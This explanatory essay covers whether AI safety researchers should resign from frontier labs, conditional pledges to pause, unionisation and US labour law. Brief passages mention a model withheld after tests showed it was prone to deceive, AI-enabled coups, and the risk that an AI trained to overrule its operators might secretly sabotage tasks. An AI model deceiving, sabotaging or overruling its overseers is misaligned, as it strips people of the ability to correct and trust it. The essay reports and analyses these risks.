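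The letter also offers researchers another place to work, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 and that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in the same month as the letter. That is less than the $300 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers, so LawZero will have to recruit people who aren't motivated only by pay.

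Bengio's advice could be sound for someone whose job is making models more capable, even if the company could hire an equally good replacement. The company would be no further ahead, and LawZero would have gained a researcher.

Bengio's advice is harder to defend for people who already work on safety. Their departure changes little at the company if they are easy to replace, and if they aren't, the company may carry on at the same speed with weaker safety work. OpenAI dropped its October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests showed that the model was more prone to deceive, and a depleted team might have missed the problem. So whether a safety researcher should take the advice depends on whether their employer acts on what they find.

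### The dispute over "Against SURA"

By early November, the essayist Scott Alexander had published a reply to this way of thinking, "Against SURA". Alexander uses SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to mean the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously should stop without waiting for anyone else. On this view, worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and even if their employer behaves better than its rivals.

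Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's argument before attacking it. Alexander distinguishes Plan A, which aims for a global pause in AI development, from Plan C, which covers everything people might do if the race continues. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so many of the good outcomes still available depend on Plan C. He argues that a race is more likely to end well if the leading companies employ people who take safety seriously, and that these are the people who would quit.

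The disagreement over quitting depends on how likely people think a continued race is to end well. Those who think a race is almost certainly fatal have little to lose by quitting, because resignations can't lower an already small chance by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would end well 90% of the time, while a continued race would end well half the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54%. If resignations by careful people reduce the race's chance of ending well from 50% to 45%, they must double the chance of a pause, to 20%, to keep the overall chance at 54%. But if the race would end well only 10% of the time, and resignations cut that to 9%, raising the chance of a pause from 10% to a little over 11% is enough to offset the loss.

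Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may never come and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a few more resignations would do the damage Alexander fears, and he expects reasonable forms of quitting and speaking out to help even if the race continues. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to go on.

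Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes the plan, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, then agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerously powerful. They use the pause to make one AI as safe as possible and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both justify speeding up on the grounds that "we are the good guys". He also cites Alexander's earlier writing, which praised logical debate as a weapon that works better for people who are right, and argues that racing works just as well for people who are wrong and sure of themselves.

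*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that a mutual pause including governments is still his first choice, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies is his second. He accepts some risk that they will fail to agree on one.

Buterin's objection is more convincing against a company that races than against an employee who stays to test its models. The weaker part of Plan C may be its reliance on a lead. In August 2026, the top three American companies were almost level, which left the most careful of them little time to spend on safety. It is also unclear how much more careful that company would be. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack partly through luck.

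The economics writer Nicholas Decker uses the same small lead to argue for staying in the race. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

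A shorter pause might avoid this problem. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes one in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company would stop its capability research on terms it sets itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. For a company three months ahead, a six-week pause would use up half the lead.

### Who stays behind, and who hears the warning

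One fear is that departures leave AI to the least cautious people. At Anthropic, 546 of 5,567 staff signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier". If half of those signers quit, and the company replaced half of those who left with people who would not have signed, the share of signers, its most openly worried staff, would fall from 9.8% to about 5%. The workforce would shrink by only about 2.5%, so the company would barely slow down.

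Supporters of quitting reply that resignations draw public attention. This argument doesn't depend on researchers being scarce, because a resignation makes news even if the researcher is replaced the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported a surge in public attention within days of Coxon's post. They add that the heads of frontier AI companies also fueled the surge by calling for a slowdown, so Coxon's post was not the only cause.

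Coxon also needed Hubinger and Marks to confirm the warning from inside, and nobody could have done that if every worried employee had quit a year earlier. The tenth resignation will probably get less coverage than the first. Publicity is therefore a good reason for some worried employees to leave, but not for all of them.

### A pledge to stop together

A researcher who quits alone gives up a job and may change nothing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), a proposal from May, tries to remove that risk with a conditional pledge, which binds only if a stated number of others make the same promise. The mirror life pause partly inspired it. It would work like this:

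1. Organizers survey staff at the frontier companies to find out whether any version of the pledge is acceptable and what stands in the way.
2. Each person who signs promises to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company sign too. The proposal leaves both numbers open.
3. A secure website checks where each signer works and keeps the names confidential.
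4. The site publishes a running count for each company under a label such as "Org. A", so that signers can see how close the pledge is to taking effect.
5. When every company reaches N, the site publishes the names and the stoppage begins.

Signers could take a vacation or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The aim is to slow the race for a while and give governments time and a reason to act.

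The pledge addresses the fear of acting alone, because signing carries little risk unless enough others sign. But people may still be tempted to let others make the sacrifice. Someone who expects their company to reach N anyway is better off, in selfish terms, not signing, because they keep their salary and still get whatever safety the stoppage brings. Signers could also back out as the count approached N, since the proposal lets people withdraw if their circumstances change. A deadline for withdrawals would help prevent this.

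The proposal also argues that the pledge would do some good even if it never took effect. If many researchers joined, that would show they were willing to make sacrifices to slow down, and the pledge's failure would show that the industry can't regulate itself. But if few joined, opponents of regulation could take that as a sign that AI researchers are not very worried.

### When one company does not join

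Suppose a pledge to stop work takes effect only if at least 100 people sign at each of three companies. If A has 300 signers, B has 150 and C has 20, then 470 people are ready to stop, but nobody does, because C's staff in effect have a veto. If everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had made this pledge instead, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each have passed 100 signers, but the pledge would probably not have taken effect because SpaceXAI had hardly any.

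The organizers could let the pledge take effect with only A and B. Suppose these two are level and three months ahead of C, and C continues at its usual speed. If the stoppage reduces output at A and B by a fraction f for K months, they lose f × K months of progress. The frontier is delayed by that amount or by three months, whichever is smaller, because once A and B have lost three months, C has caught up and their further losses no longer delay the frontier.

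| Length of stoppage | Output lost at A and B | Progress lost by A and B | Delay to the frontier | Who leads afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | A and B, by 1.8 months |
| 12 months | 20% | 2.4 months | 2.4 months | A and B, by 0.6 months |
| 6 months | 100% | 6 months | 3 months | C, by 3 months |
| 12 months | 40% | 4.8 months | 3 months | C, by 1.8 months |

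A walkout by 30% of researchers might cause a loss of roughly 20%. A partial stoppage like this can work without C taking part, but a complete stoppage needs C. Otherwise it would gain a delay of only three months and give the lead to C, the company whose staff worried least. In practice, C might slow down because it had nobody to copy, or speed up by hiring people who had changed their minds about stopping.

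The same limit applies to countries. The proposal lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and concedes that Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny and worse consequences than losing a job. Without Chinese researchers, a pledge by every American company could gain at most three to seven months, the length of the American lead, unless the Chinese companies also slowed. That might still be enough time for a government to pass an emergency measure it had already drafted.

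### Names, visas and dismissals

The website would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers. The proposal acknowledges that it has no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Cryptographers have built systems for reporting sexual assault that disclose a report only when enough people name the same person. A similar design could hide signers' names, even from the organizers, until enough people had signed, but it would still need a way to verify that each signer was a real employee.

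Visas are a harder problem. About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, according to figures the proposal cites. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job has 60 days to find another sponsor, far less than a six-month stoppage. Nonprofits are exempt from the annual limit on these visas and could hire some of the people affected, but they would need real work and funding for them, possibly for dozens of people at once.

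Employers have punished dissent before. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, all of whom worked on safety, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" that "Pacing the Frontier" made popular. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time. They write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either way, employees who are unsure what could get them fired will hesitate to put their names on a list.

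### What a union could demand

A union lets staff bargain without leaving. Staff don't need to be as scarce for a union to work as they do for a plan to slow AI, because a dispute only has to cost the employer more than giving way would.

In May 2026, British employees of Google DeepMind voted to unionize, a first at a frontier AI company. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Lovely) reports three of their demands: a commitment not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refused, they would consider "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve major products such as Gemini but make enough minor updates that managers would not notice.

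US labor law would offer little protection to researchers who kept the conditional pledge by coming to work and doing only safety research. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. According to The Nation (2025), an employer that lets staff discuss non-work topics must also let them discuss their working conditions. But the Act generally does not protect employees who stay on the job and do only the parts they approve of.

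The law also excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline or direct others, and managers who make company policy. A team leader is not automatically a supervisor, but many senior researchers, who are often the hardest employees to replace, probably count as supervisors or managers.

American law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which mostly excludes demands about the product itself. A company can refuse to discuss whether to train a larger model or sign a military contract, because those are business decisions. Of the DeepMind staff's demands, only the right to refuse a project would easily count as a term of employment. A union could still achieve a lot indirectly by bargaining for dismissal only with just cause, protection for people who raise concerns, and shares that keep vesting during a dispute.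 *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* similarly argues that secure jobs would make employees more willing to speak up or blow the whistle.

Researchers who publicly criticize their employer's product also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programs without mentioning their labor dispute. Researchers who call a model dangerous have more legal protection if they connect the danger to their own working conditions. Whistleblower law covers only some of the remaining cases. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* describes a 2024 letter in which AI staff complained that such protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California has since given some employees of frontier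 AI companies protection for reporting catastrophic risks.

Under a rule that dates from 1938, an employer may permanently replace workers who strike for better terms, and those workers get only a preference for later openings. Workers can get their jobs back if they strike over an employer's illegal conduct. A strike over safety would usually count as a strike for better terms or have no legal protection at all, so only people the company could not replace could join one without risking their jobs.

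*The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (2026), by Columbia labor law professor Kate Andrias, lists further obstacles. Employers can delay recognizing a union for months or years, and they face almost no penalty for illegally firing organizers. An American employer has to bargain only with its own staff, so a union at one company can't set rules for its rivals. Only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. *The Uncertain Future of the NLRB* adds that the Trump administration has weakened the board that enforces workers' right to organize. Andrias still thinks AI engineers have more power than they realize, and points to the Hollywood writers and actors who won limits on studios' use of AI by striking.

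A union might not want what safety advocates want. A contributor to the online discussion *Unions for AI safety?* suspects that most researchers want development to go at least as fast as their managers do, and recalls people who left Google because it was too cautious. About one in ten Anthropic employees signed the July statement, far short of the majority an American union needs to win recognition. Another contributor replies that the comparison should be between management alone and management that has to bargain with a union, and expects the second to be more careful. That seems likely where staff want a right to refuse or protection for critics, but less likely where they own shares whose value depends on the next model.

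### Spending the power while it lasts

Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete, and that if they succeed, they will lose their bargaining power before everyone else does. Once AI can do AI research, companies can buy chips instead of hiring the most expensive workers in the world. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) says workers are already losing leverage across the tech industry, largely because of AI.

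If that is right, staff should ask for things that will last after they lose their power. A promise that an employer keeps only because it fears resignations is likely to lapse once it stops fearing them. DeepMind's history illustrates the risk. Lovely recounts that when Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and they stayed. By the spring of 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose.

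Laws, outside audits and control over computing power all have someone other than the staff to enforce them:

- A law binds a company whoever works there, but employees can't pass one. They can push their employer to support a bill, as OpenAI staff say they did in Illinois and California.
- Auditors need access that companies are reluctant to give. Researchers could insist on that access while their employer still needs them, for example as a condition of accepting a job.
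- Limits on computing power would keep working even after full automation, because AI researchers need chips too. Staff don't control the supply, but they know how to build the tools that would let governments check how companies use it.

By next year, the evidence of danger may be stronger and the public may be angrier. But if the chance of winning a rule falls from 30% this year to 15% next year, waiting is better only if next year's rule would be more than twice as valuable.

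Researchers' power may not steadily decline. Automation could at first strengthen the few people who do what AI still can't. According to Jacobin, workers can also find new sources of power, but only by taking on their employers. A small victory this year, such as a right to refuse, might make a larger one possible later. Lovely doesn't expect employees to persuade their companies to give up automating work altogether, but he thinks they have more influence over whether their bosses sign a contract with the Pentagon.

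### If machines do the work, who refuses?

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a small group that controlled capable AI systems would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

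Military targeting already involves fewer people who might object. Using Project Maven's software, about 20 people in an Army corps matched the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful order, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86% among 2,000 people and 2% among 20. Surveillance could change similarly. Lovely quotes Dario Amodei's fear that a future AI could read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government. A human staff large enough to do that would probably include someone who leaked the plan.

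The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", systems that refuse to break the law even when their owner tells them to. Today's researchers could train such refusals into models, and the refusals might keep working after the researchers had lost their own power to refuse.

Such systems would still be a poor substitute for human conscience. A system that refused only unlawful orders would carry out harmful orders that were lawful. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the Pentagon can legally buy Americans' private data and use AI to build profiles of their loyalties and movements. Whoever controls the model could also retrain it and change every copy at once, whereas they would have to persuade 2,000 people one at a time.

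Governments may not want to buy a system that might refuse. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a risk partly because it feared the company could disable its software during an operation. Safety researchers also worry that an AI taught to overrule its operators might do so when it is wrong. An AI that openly declines a task is less dangerous than one that secretly sabotages it, because people can still do the job themselves or correct the system. But researchers cannot yet control AI behavior reliably enough to train a model to decline openly and never sabotage.
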